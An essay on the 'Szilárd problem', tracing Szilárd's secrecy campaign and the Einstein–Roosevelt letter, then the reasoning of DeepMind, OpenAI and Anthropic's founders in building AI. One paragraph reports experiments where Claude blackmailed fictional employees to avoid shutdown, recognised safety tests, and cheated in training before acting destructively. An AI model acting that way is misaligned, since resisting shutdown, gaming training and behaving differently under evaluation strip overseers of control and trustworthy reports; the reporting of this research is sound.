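# The "Szilárd problem": safety-minded founders who speed up a dangerous technology

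## How Szilárd came to ask for the bomb he feared

Leo Szilárd was a Hungarian-born physicist who foresaw the atomic bomb, tried to keep its physics secret, and then urged the United States to work on it because he feared that Germany would get there first. Like anyone who helps build a technology they fear so that someone worse doesn't build it first, he risked bringing the danger sooner. "Szilárd problem" is a convenient label for this predicament, not an established term. The founders of the AI companies DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have faced a version of it, since they feared advanced AI and built it partly because they trusted others less.

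The fear behind the letter that Szilárd drafted with Albert Einstein in 1939 was real. It is much less certain that the letter started the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs, as is popularly claimed.

### Fission and the chain reaction

In fission, a neutron (an uncharged particle) splits a heavy nucleus into smaller pieces, which fly apart at high speed. The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the effect in uranium in December 1938, and the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks. One split nucleus releases far too little energy to be of use, but it also releases two or three neutrons. If on average more than one of these splits another nucleus, the fissions multiply in a chain reaction. Eighty doublings turn a single fission into about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

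Whether uranium can sustain such a reaction depends on where the neutrons go. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the variety that slow neutrons split; nearly all the rest is uranium-238. A reactor can run on the natural mixture if it contains a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. A bomb needs uranium highly enriched in uranium-235, or plutonium, an element that forms from uranium-238 inside a reactor. In early 1939 nobody had seriously considered either material, and physicists who thought about bombs at all imagined using tons of natural uranium.

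### The idea of 1933 and the secret patent

Szilárd conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission, as Bernstein (1987) notes in *Leo Szilard*. He had left Berlin that spring, soon after Hitler took power, and settled in London. In September Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist in Britain, dismissed the hope of useful energy from the atom as "moonshine", which Szilárd took as a provocation. According to Szilárd's biographer in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *William Lanouette's Interview* (2014), he was waiting at a traffic light on Southampton Row when he realized that if some element gave out two neutrons for each one it absorbed, and enough of it lay close together, the reaction would grow by itself. He had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic war destroys the world's major cities, and he thought of weapons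 as well as power from the start.

In 1934 he patented the idea in Britain and asked the government to keep the patent secret, warning of explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". The Army was not interested, but the Admiralty eventually took the patent, with help from the Oxford physicist F. A. Lindemann.

Historians disagree about what Szilárd wanted from the patent. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, treats it as an attempt at control, since a patent was the only way a scientist could restrict the use of his work. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, gave a different reading in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) to Katja Grace, who was studying the case for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. He said that a secret military patent would oblige security officials and engineers to examine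 the idea, and that Szilárd hoped they would then pay for research. Grace left the motive open in her 2015 report and found that the patent neither hid the technology nor interested the military, according to the summary in MIRI's *New report*.

Wellerstein also argued that Szilárd's foresight has been exaggerated. Szilárd patented the idea that a chain reaction would follow if some nuclear process started with one neutron and yielded more than one. He knew of no such process, and the candidates he proposed were wrong. Some colleagues thought him something of a crank in 1934, with reason. But because he had brooded on the idea for years, he understood the importance of fission faster than almost anyone when it was discovered.

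### The campaign to withhold results

By January 1939 Szilárd was in New York, where he took his worries to Enrico Fermi at Columbia University. Fermi responded to the suggestion of secrecy with "Nuts!" Szilárd later recalled that both men wanted to be cautious but disagreed about what caution required. Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and preferred to play the possibility down, while Szilárd thought it more cautious to assume that it would work and act accordingly.

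In 1935 Szilárd had already proposed to Lindemann that physicists share dangerous results only among laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that people would call this premature "until it will be too late to take any action". The 1939 version of the scheme, which Weart reconstructs from the surviving cables and letters, took account of physicists' careers. They would still send papers to the journals, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them.

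The plan got surprisingly far. By mid-March, Columbia's physicists had shown that fission releases neutrons, and they asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing their papers. A rival group in Washington agreed to cooperate, and in Britain Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that a bomb was practical or that secrecy would last, but he too went along and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait.

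That left Paris, where Frédéric Joliot-Curie worked with Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski. In March they had published the finding that fission releases neutrons, but not yet how many, and a chain reaction depended on that number. Szilárd had written to Joliot-Curie on 2 February, saying that a cable would follow if anyone agreed on secrecy. Fermi wrote two days later on another matter and did not mention secrecy. The cable did not come until the end of March. It was signed by Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, and the French assumed the effort was a private venture by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group.

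They had other reasons to refuse. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle. The group thought a bomb was many years off and industrial power much closer, and feared that without priority they would not get the money to develop it. They doubted that manuscripts circulating through four countries would stay out of Germany. An American news service had also mistakenly reported that the Washington group had observed the same neutrons, so the secret seemed to be out. Smyth (1945), in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account, gives a simpler reason, a single letter in the *Physical Review* submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. The French cable cites the news report, which favours Weart's version.

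In early April Joliot-Curie cabled that he favored publishing. On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Many physicists now took the chain reaction seriously. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. German officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April, and a secret project in the War Office followed immediately (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). In Britain the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his own government.

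Weart judges that Szilárd's plan had come "within an inch of success", but French silence would probably have kept the secret for only months. In the six years before fission became public, only Szilárd and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction. Afterwards, Ord points out, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week of one another. German physicists were also able to measure the neutrons that fission released.

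### What Einstein asked Roosevelt for

Szilárd and two fellow Hungarians, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, worried that Germany would obtain uranium ore from the Belgian Congo. Szilárd turned to Einstein, who knew the Queen of Belgium. Their talks led to the Einstein–Szilárd letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939. Einstein helped write the letter as well as signing it. In *Virtual Tour*, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* quotes his biographer Walter Isaacson, who describes him as "deeply involved in writing it".

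Einstein's requests in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939) were modest. He wrote that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium now seemed almost certain in the immediate future, and that bombs were conceivable, "though much less certain". A single bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a port, but it might well be too heavy for an aircraft. He suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone he trusted, perhaps unofficially, to keep in touch with the physicists. This person would keep government departments informed and recommend action, above all on securing uranium ore. He would also speed up the experiments, then funded from university budgets, by finding private donors and perhaps getting help from industrial laboratories. Einstein ended by reporting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over.

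Einstein's letter contained no request for a bomb programme, or even for public money, but many accounts conflate it with the Manhattan Project. The Library of Congress' *Einstein's Fateful Letter* (2020) describes the letter as leading to the project, and the timeline in Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022), an essay on mistaken arms races, describes it as advocating one. Szilárd himself advocated more than the letter did. The US Department of Energy's history, in OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, counts him among the most vocal supporters of a programme to develop bombs.

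### From the letter to the decision of 1941

Alexander Sachs, an economist and unofficial adviser to Roosevelt, brought the President the letter on 11 October 1939. Roosevelt was noncommittal at first, but by breakfast the next day he was persuaded. He set up the Uranium Committee, which consisted of Lyman Briggs, director of the Bureau of Standards, and one ordnance officer each from the Army and the Navy. The discussion at its first meeting, on 21 October, more or less followed a memorandum by Szilárd. The committee reported that atomic power and an atomic bomb were both possibilities, and recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for measurements.

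Very little happened for two years after that, as the spending figures show. The totals for the two longer periods come from Ord, who drew on the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson.

| Date or period | US money for uranium work | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | $6,000, the first transfer from the Army and Navy | Smyth |
| November 1940 | $40,000, a contract with Columbia | Smyth |
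| By November 1941 | about $300,000 approved, over sixteen projects | Smyth |
| October 1939 to September 1942 | about $15 million in all | Ord |
| September 1942 to August 1945 | about $1.8 billion | Ord |

The last three years cost more than a hundred times as much as the three before them. The $15 million for the earlier period makes the early effort look larger than it was, since nearly all of it must have come after November 1941. By that month the government had approved several million dollars for the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology alone.

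In Britain in the spring of 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees from Nazi rule, calculated that a bomb of separated uranium-235 would work with fast neutrons and need little enough of the material to be feasible. The Americans had been thinking about slow neutrons, but a slow-neutron bomb fizzles because heat drives the uranium apart before most of it has reacted. A British committee code-named MAUD took up the question and concluded in its July 1941 report that a uranium bomb was feasible.

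Briggs filed the report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over that summer to find out why nobody had answered. He gave the British results directly to Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, who joined him in pressing the case in Washington. Smyth's account gives Oliphant a smaller role, as one of several people urging a larger effort. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, and his colleague James Conant had seen a draft of the report informally that summer. Bush presented the British view to Roosevelt, who agreed, on 9 October 1941 by Belfield's dating, to broaden the work, pay for it from a special source and exchange information fully with the British. A review by the US National Academy of Sciences followed in November. Its members had not seen the British report and were more conservative, but they also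 supported expansion. The programme to produce bombs began only in late 1942, when the Army took over.

### How much the letter mattered

Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, thinks Einstein's letter made little difference. By early 1941 the Uranium Committee had concluded that bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to arrive soon, and if the government had left it at that, the United States would probably not have had a weapon by the summer of 1945. The push to go faster came from Britain, and it succeeded when Bush took the work away from the committee. Wellerstein also suspects that some other part of government would have formed a similar committee anyway, since Columbia's George Pegram had put Fermi in touch with the Navy in March 1939, months before the letter. In MIRI's summary, Grace similarly concludes that the letter prompted the committee, but that the committee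 does not appear to have caused the later acceleration.

The Nuclear Museum, by contrast, holds that there is "no doubt" the letter was vital, citing the quick creation of the committee and the move to development in 1941. But those events came two years apart, and the people who drove the later one were working around Briggs. Wellerstein conceded a better argument for the letter to Grace, which is that the committee drew in several scientists who might otherwise have gone to other war work. Its first $6,000 also bought graphite for Columbia, where Fermi's measurements soon showed that a reactor was likely to work. This helped the development of the reactor, and so of plutonium, though it is hard to estimate how many months it saved. But the committee that Szilárd had helped to create was also where the MAUD report sat unread.

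George Thomson, who sent the final MAUD report to Conant, had first gone to the British government because of the French paper of April 1939. Szilárd had tried to stop that paper's publication, and his failure may have contributed more to the American bomb than his reaching Roosevelt did.

Belfield makes a far larger claim, that scientists plausibly brought the bomb forward "by perhaps a decade". He argues that the United States would not have attempted a crash programme without the advocacy and labour of the whole community of nuclear scientists. Peak spending reached 0.4 per cent of national income, which he thinks a peacetime government would have struggled to justify, and the Soviet Union caught up in four years only by spying on the American work. The estimate of a decade is a judgement about politics after 1945, and nobody can check it closely. It is compatible with Wellerstein's view,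 because the work of thousands of people can make a great difference even if a letter makes almost none.

Szilárd belongs on both sides of that distinction. If he personally hastened the bomb, it was more likely through his physics. In July 1939 he thought of the efficient design for a reactor, a lattice of uranium lumps spaced through the moderator, and he later helped Fermi build the first one, which ran in Chicago in December 1942. The German programme did not try a lattice until February 1945.

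### What the secrecy achieved

After Joliot-Curie's refusal, Szilárd kept pressing physicists not to publish their fission research, and from 1940 he had more success. In February he held back his own paper on reactor design. In the spring he proposed withholding the measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper at the proposal, but Szilárd, with Pegram's backing, got him to agree. In May Szilárd persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting the element later named plutonium. By the summer Gregory Breit, a physicist who had long discussed the problem with Szilárd and Wigner, was running a voluntary system under which journal editors sent him papers on fission before printing them.

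The largest claims concern Fermi's measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons to serve as a moderator, and the German project turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Weart wrote that if Fermi's value had been published, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed".

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) undercut this account in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. Both sides measured how far neutrons travelled through graphite before capture, a distance L, and calculated the absorption σₐ from the formula σₐ = 1/(3N²σₛL²), where N is the density of atoms and σₛ measures how readily carbon scatters neutrons. Their value of σₛ was too low, so both overestimated absorption by roughly a fifth. With modern values, the absorption of Bothe's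 graphite, from the firm Siemens, was 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 to 5.5 for the American graphites and about 3.2 for pure carbon. Bothe was therefore wrong about carbon but right about the graphite he could get. Most of the difference in absorption came from boron. American manufacturers had an exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, while Siemens had lost its imports of American coke in January 1940.

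German physicists would still have learned from Fermi's number that impurities were to blame. But Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen detected the boron within months of Bothe's experiment, and the German project did not return to graphite. Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and according to Ord the countries that could have used it seem not to have noticed. The Germans also worked out the plutonium route for themselves by July 1940, two months after Turner agreed to delay publishing his paper.

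According to MIRI, Grace concluded that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but perhaps with little consequence, because that project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) argues that Germany never started a bomb programme. If so, even "slowed" may overstate the effect. The campaign's lasting product was a system of secrecy, which passed from Breit's volunteers to civilian officials and then to the Army. But Soviet scientists noticed that the names of prominent American physicists had vanished from the journals, and concluded that the United States must be working on a bomb.

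## Why the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic chose to build

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls reasoned as Szilárd did in the 1940 memorandum that brought their calculation to the British government. *Why would anyone build it?* (Tallarita, 2026), which compares the physicists' reasons with those of AI developers, quotes the memorandum from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. Frisch and Peierls wrote that no structure could withstand the bomb, and that its radioactivity would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might find it unsuitable as a weapon. They still wanted Britain to build one. They argued that Germany might conceivably be developing the same weapon, that no shelter would protect people on a large scale, and that the most effective reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar weapon". Separating the uranium would take months at best, so they thought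 Britain should start because a German programme was possible, rather than wait for proof that Germany had a bomb.

James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron, recalled in 1969 that he had realized in the spring of 1941 that a nuclear bomb was "not only possible—it was inevitable", since others would soon have the same ideas and some country would act on them. He started taking sleeping pills, and 28 years later he didn't think he had gone a night without them. In 1943 he became head of the British mission to the Manhattan Project.

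Frisch and Peierls worried specifically about Germany, but Chadwick's argument would have held even if Germany had left the war. The founders of the AI companies have used both arguments, with different emphasis.

### DeepMind, 2010

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn almost any intellectual task, when most researchers thought the goal remote or slightly disreputable. Legg had been thinking about the danger for years. In his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, he wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster.

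In June 2011, when few people had heard of DeepMind, Legg answered written questions from the blogger Alexander Kruel. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind, and gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. He put the chance of human extinction soon after that at maybe 5 per cent, maybe 50, and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

Legg's answers also suggest why someone with these fears would build the technology. He saw a chicken-and-egg problem: researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, so any abstract analysis of how to make one safe would be shaky. He thought too few people were aware of the risk, but he worried that once more of them were, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

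DeepMind had no obvious rival comparable to Nazi Germany. Hassabis liked to compare the company to the Apollo programme, a concentrated scientific effort towards a single goal. The founders seem to have hoped that people who took the danger seriously could get far ahead before anyone else tried. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind for a reported £400 million and reportedly agreed to set up an ethics board.

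### OpenAI, 2015

Google's purchase of DeepMind gave OpenAI's founders a rival, which DeepMind's founders had lacked. Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. On 25 May he emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

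Altman then asked Musk whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought he could recruit many of the fifty or so best researchers. A nonprofit could hold the technology on behalf of the world, while the staff earned what they might at a successful startup. Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation. Altman's email contains Chadwick's argument, followed directly by a version of Frisch and Peierls's. He used the Manhattan Project as a model for recruiting, and did not mention that many of its scientists had lost control of what they made.

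Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI in December 2015, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), a Bloomberg television profile, describes the young OpenAI as a nonprofit that promised "a safe, more open path" to superintelligence. In the announcement, the founders wrote that it was hard to imagine how much damage human-level AI could do if people built or used it incorrectly. They wanted a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. Researchers would publish their work, and OpenAI would share any patents and spread AI as widely as was safe.

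The fear behind OpenAI was mostly of concentrated power. Musk wrote to colleagues in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its philosophy was one mind ruling the world. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman told him that they too feared Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. For the same reason, they concluded that OpenAI should not adopt a structure that would let Musk become a dictator.

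OpenAI's founders cared less about openness than its name suggests. A few weeks after the launch, Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. Sutskever's reason was that "open" meant everyone would benefit from the AI.

### Anthropic, 2021

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and helped develop scaling laws, which predict that language models improve with more data and computing power, even without a new algorithm. In 2021 he, his sister Daniela and five other former colleagues founded Anthropic.

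Dario Amodei told the interviewer Nikhil Kamath, in a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, that Anthropic's founders had held two convictions. The first was that scaling would work, and they were starting to persuade OpenAI of it. The second concerned safety, and he felt they were making no progress on it. Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) similarly reports that he left to build a more trusted model.

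Amodei later gave a harsher account of why he left OpenAI. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an extended interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, he said he left because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to be honest or to hold the values they professed. Disagreements about safety alone would not have made him leave, he said, since Anthropic's own staff have such disagreements with him. He was speaking five years after he left, about a direct competitor. Altman has said that he mostly trusts Anthropic.

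Reporting by The Information, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), gives some support to Amodei's version. Amodei had long feared that Altman and OpenAI would end up controlling the most powerful AI, and some people at Anthropic joked that this fear was a syndrome. While OpenAI was still encouraging staff to share their research, he pushed for reviews of "information hazards" and made much of his team's code private. Before GPT-3's training began, his safety team worried that the model might reach AGI, which delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for months. GPT-3 was nowhere near AGI, but the team had been cautious in Szilárd's sense rather than Fermi's, by assuming that a dangerous technology would work.

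Anthropic's founders made their public case in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). They believed that AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and they were not confident it would go well. Much of the document explains why a safety organisation should train large models: the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety techniques work only on large models. Anthropic acknowledged that safety-minded research could hasten the arrival of dangerous systems, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier. And if making AI safe proved impossible, a lab at the frontier could gather the evidence and raise the alarm.

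The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic thus each trusted an earlier safety-minded company less than themselves to build AI. They also disagreed about whom to distrust. Musk feared Hassabis as a would-be dictator, but Amodei, who has known Hassabis for fifteen years, cites him as a competitor he trusts.

### The four premises

The case for founding these companies rests on four claims, and a person can accept some of them without the others.

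The most basic argument for building is that the technology is coming anyway. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation, and that if one company held back, its rivals would get there "nearly as fast". Even a halt across all the democracies would not bind authoritarian countries, and he sees no way to make them stop.

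Amodei's "nearly as fast" is a stronger claim than Chadwick's, which was that some country would build the bomb sooner or later. Chadwick's claim leaves open a difference of years or decades, so a founder needs the stronger one to argue that his own company does little harm by speeding things up. The stronger claim was much easier to believe in 2021, when several well-funded laboratories were training large models, than in 2010, when DeepMind had almost no competitors. It also became truer partly because of what the earlier founders did.

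Amodei has shifted his emphasis. In September 2026 he told CBS News, "We need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). This doesn't contradict his case for building AI if he means that everyone should slow down. In January he had already described a way to achieve a "slight moderation" of the pace, in which democracies would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to autocracies, then use the resulting lead to build more carefully. But the more feasible a general slowdown is, the less the founders can justify joining the race by calling it inevitable.

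The founders also claim that someone worse would otherwise lead. Altman was worried about Google, and Amodei about OpenAI and, in his recent writing, above all about authoritarian states. The wartime parallel gives this claim limited support. Frisch and Peierls wanted a bomb to deter Germany from using its own, which could work even if Germany got one. But a careful AI company does not deter a careless one from having an accident. To reduce that danger, it must take the lead from the careless company, change its behaviour, or find safety methods that it will use. Deterrence does fit Amodei's fear of conquest by an autocracy with better AI, but that is more a reason for a country to have the technology than for particular founders to start a company.

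Amodei's essay offers good evidence for the third claim, that safety research needs frontier models. When Anthropic told Claude in an experiment that it was about to be shut down, Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled its shutdown, and models from other companies often did the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some of its safety evaluations as tests. When Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible, it cheated and then behaved destructively in other ways, as if it had decided it was a bad person. Anthropic found this last effect in environments from its real training process, and largely fixed it by changing the instructions. Legg's abstract analysis of 2011 would be unlikely to have revealed such a problem or its remedy. These results show that researchers need access to capable models, but not that their employer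 has to train and sell them, unless nobody else would grant the access.

Finally, the founders claim that a leading company can set standards for the rest, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In the extended interview he describes a friendly form and a coercive one. In the friendly form, Anthropic does interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model, and Hassabis's company takes it up because it looks worthwhile. In the coercive form, less scrupulous companies follow grudgingly, sometimes while pretending to do something else, because they will look bad if most of the industry is doing the right thing. A commercial lead strengthens this influence, which Amodei says is the value of being the preeminent company. His evidence is his own experience of rivals copying Anthropic, though an outsider might wonder how much they would have done anyway. On this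 argument, a safety-minded company also has to keep making its models more capable to stay at the front.

### Amodei's choice of Szilárd

Chang interviewed Amodei in the main episode of Bloomberg's *The Circuit*, which aired in June 2026. She mentioned that Rhodes's book was one of his favourites and asked whether he saw parallels between himself and Oppenheimer. According to Cockatoo's machine transcript, he answered that he identified most with Szilárd, "who was the one who first had the idea" of a chain reaction. He regarded Oppenheimer as in some ways "a failure case". He said that larger-than-life figures at the centre of everything would not get the world through this, and that there had to be checks and balances everywhere.

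Amodei's comparison differs somewhat from the one the Szilárd problem suggests. He picked out Szilárd's distance from the centre of power and his foresight, perhaps thinking of his own early belief in scaling. He did not mention that Szilárd had asked for the bomb to be built, or that he later failed to restrain it.

Chang then reminded Amodei that he had put the chance of civilizational collapse at roughly 10 to 25 per cent, and asked whether something Anthropic built might cause it. Amodei did not dispute the figure. He said he hoped not, and attributed the danger to how simple the recipe is and how many countries and companies are involved, with new companies appearing "if the void isn't filled". According to the published summary of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he also claims that Anthropic lowers the probability more than it raises it.

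Amodei also compared Anthropic to an airline that was ten times safer than its competitors but could not promise that it would never crash. Chang objected that nobody would board a plane with a 25 per cent chance of crashing. Her objection is fair if people can avoid the risks of AI as they can avoid a flight. Amodei has to reply that they can't, because AI is coming anyway and some company will expose them to its risks. But in that case most people never chose to take those risks, and the founders are asking them to accept a comparison of risks that the founders made on their behalf.

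### When building lowers the risk

That comparison can be written as an inequality. Let *a* be the risk that a new company adds by bringing the technology sooner, *q* the chance that its presence decides how the technology is handled, and *r* the fall in risk if it does. If the risk without the company is *p*, the risk with it is *p* + *a* − *q* × *r*. Building helps only if

*q* × *r* > *a*

Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a 30 per cent chance of being decisive (*q* = 0.3), and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe falls by 10 percentage points (*r* = 10). The expected reduction in risk is 3 points. If greater speed adds 2 points of risk, building lowers the total by 1 point. If it adds 4, building raises the total by 1, even if the founders are sincere. With *r* at 10, building reduces risk only if the company has more than a 20 per cent chance of being decisive in the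 first case and more than 40 per cent in the second.

Lowering the risk by 10 percentage points would be a lot for one company to achieve. If the risk without the company were 10 per cent, the bottom of Amodei's range, the company would have to remove all of it. If the risk were 25 per cent, the company would have to remove two-fifths of it.

Each of the founders' premises supports a favorable estimate of one of these quantities. If others would build AI nearly as fast, *a* is small. If the likely alternative is much worse, or if frontier research produces safety methods that work, *r* is large. If rivals copy the leader's standards, *q* is larger than one would expect from the company's share of the field.

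But *q* and *a* tend to rise together. A minor laboratory hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives, but it also has little influence over how anyone handles it. A leading laboratory has that influence, but competitors learn from its successes what is possible, and investors fund more AI development because of them. Founders who say that their company matters a great deal for safety and very little for speed therefore have to explain why the two effects differ so much. Amodei's race to the top is the best available explanation, because good practices might spread through the industry without making anyone's models more capable.

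The inequality counts only the risk of catastrophe. Amodei also expects AI to bring a century of medical progress in a few years, so for him delay means deaths that could have been prevented. The inequality also compares founding a company with doing nothing, when it should compare it with what people of the founders' talents might have achieved by working on safety in a university or pressing governments to act.

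Nobody can measure *q*, *r* or *a* before starting, and people who fear AI will guess very differently. Those who rate their own influence highest, and the harm from extra speed lowest, are the most likely to start a company. So even if everyone estimates honestly and the guesses are right on average, those who start companies will tend to have been too optimistic.

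## Whether there was a race, and whether the founders sped it up

Critics of the founders believe that such optimism has already done damage. They argue that people who feared AGI began working on it when hardly anyone else was, made the goal respectable, drew talent and money to it, and showed much larger companies that it was achievable. In their view, the founders overestimated the determination of the rivals they wanted to forestall, who began to race in earnest only after the founders had shown them how.

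In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder and one of the earliest writers to warn of the danger, had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Altman said Yudkowsky had gotten many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

If the critics are right about the rivals, the founders had less risk to remove than they supposed. The founders also added more risk than they admit if they sped up the technology as much as the critics claim.

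### The bomb and the missile gap

Haydn Belfield argues in a 2022 essay that some of the ablest people of the 1940s and 1950s were convinced they were racing a totalitarian power for survival, and that they were wrong both times. They helped start what he calls mistaken races, crash programmes against a rival who wasn't running one. The main effect was that dangerous weapons were built sooner.

His second case began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the satellite Sputnik. A report to President Eisenhower warned of a "missile gap", and the US Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, worked seventy-hour weeks on how to deter a surprise attack, and didn't join the pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect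 it. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. Belfield thinks the American programme led to intercontinental missiles being built around five years earlier than they otherwise would have been. The programme did not slow down when the estimate changed.

The Soviet Union made the same kind of mistake in the 1970s. President Nixon had closed the American biological weapons programme, but Soviet leaders assumed that the United States was cheating on the treaty banning such weapons. Partly for that reason, they built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

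### What Germany was doing

The German case is less simple than the missile gap because Germany did have a uranium project, which began in April 1939, three months before Einstein signed his letter. Ord considers a German bomb a serious threat even with hindsight. Germany committed politically earlier than the United States, and it had the industrial capacity, since it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the Americans spent on the bomb. By April 1942 German physicists had an experimental reactor that produced more neutrons than they put in, three months before the Americans did. Germany's great weakness was a shortage of outstanding scientists, because half of its nuclear physicists whose work others had cited before 1933 had emigrated.

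After the war Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, recognized that he and his colleagues could have asked for a far larger programme after the reactor result of 1942. They did not, and that June the German leadership decided against a crash programme. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the labour and materials. An accident in the prototype reactor set the work back further, and the project never achieved a self-sustaining reaction.

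The United States gave its atomic bomb project top priority in September 1942, three months after Germany had dropped the idea of building a bomb and when nearly all the American spending was still to come. Szilárd's fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, but it was out of date by the time the government fully acted on it.

The Allies made surprisingly little effort to find out whether they were in a race. They repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water, but they seem to have done very little spying on the German physicists until after the Normandy landings of 1944, when the Americans sent agents ahead of the troops. Better intelligence might not have settled the matter, because Germany could have reversed its decision not to pursue a bomb, and a report that the enemy has given up is hard to trust in wartime. But even when the evidence was fairly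 clear, almost everyone kept working, and only Joseph Rotblat resigned over it. Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing".

Belfield grants that the scientists were arguably right to join, given what they knew. He advises being highly confident that a rival is sprinting before starting a sprint. This seems too strict for 1940, when even a modest chance that only Hitler would have the bomb was intolerable and a research programme cost little. It is better advice for 1942 and after. The possibility of a German bomb was a good reason to start research, but not to spend $1.8 billion without continuing evidence of the threat.

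### Google, OpenAI and China as rivals

OpenAI's founders were right that Google could build advanced AI. It owned DeepMind and employed the researchers who in 2017 published the transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models. But Google was in no hurry to release what it had. It demonstrated LaMDA, a fluent chatbot, in 2021 and gave the public only limited access. Google before 2022 was therefore a little like Germany before June 1942. It had able people and a serious project, but no crash programme to release a product.

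Several of Anthropic's founders had led the work at OpenAI that worried them, so they can hardly have been mistaken about it. In their case, it is unclear whether a second company would slow OpenAI down or speed it up.

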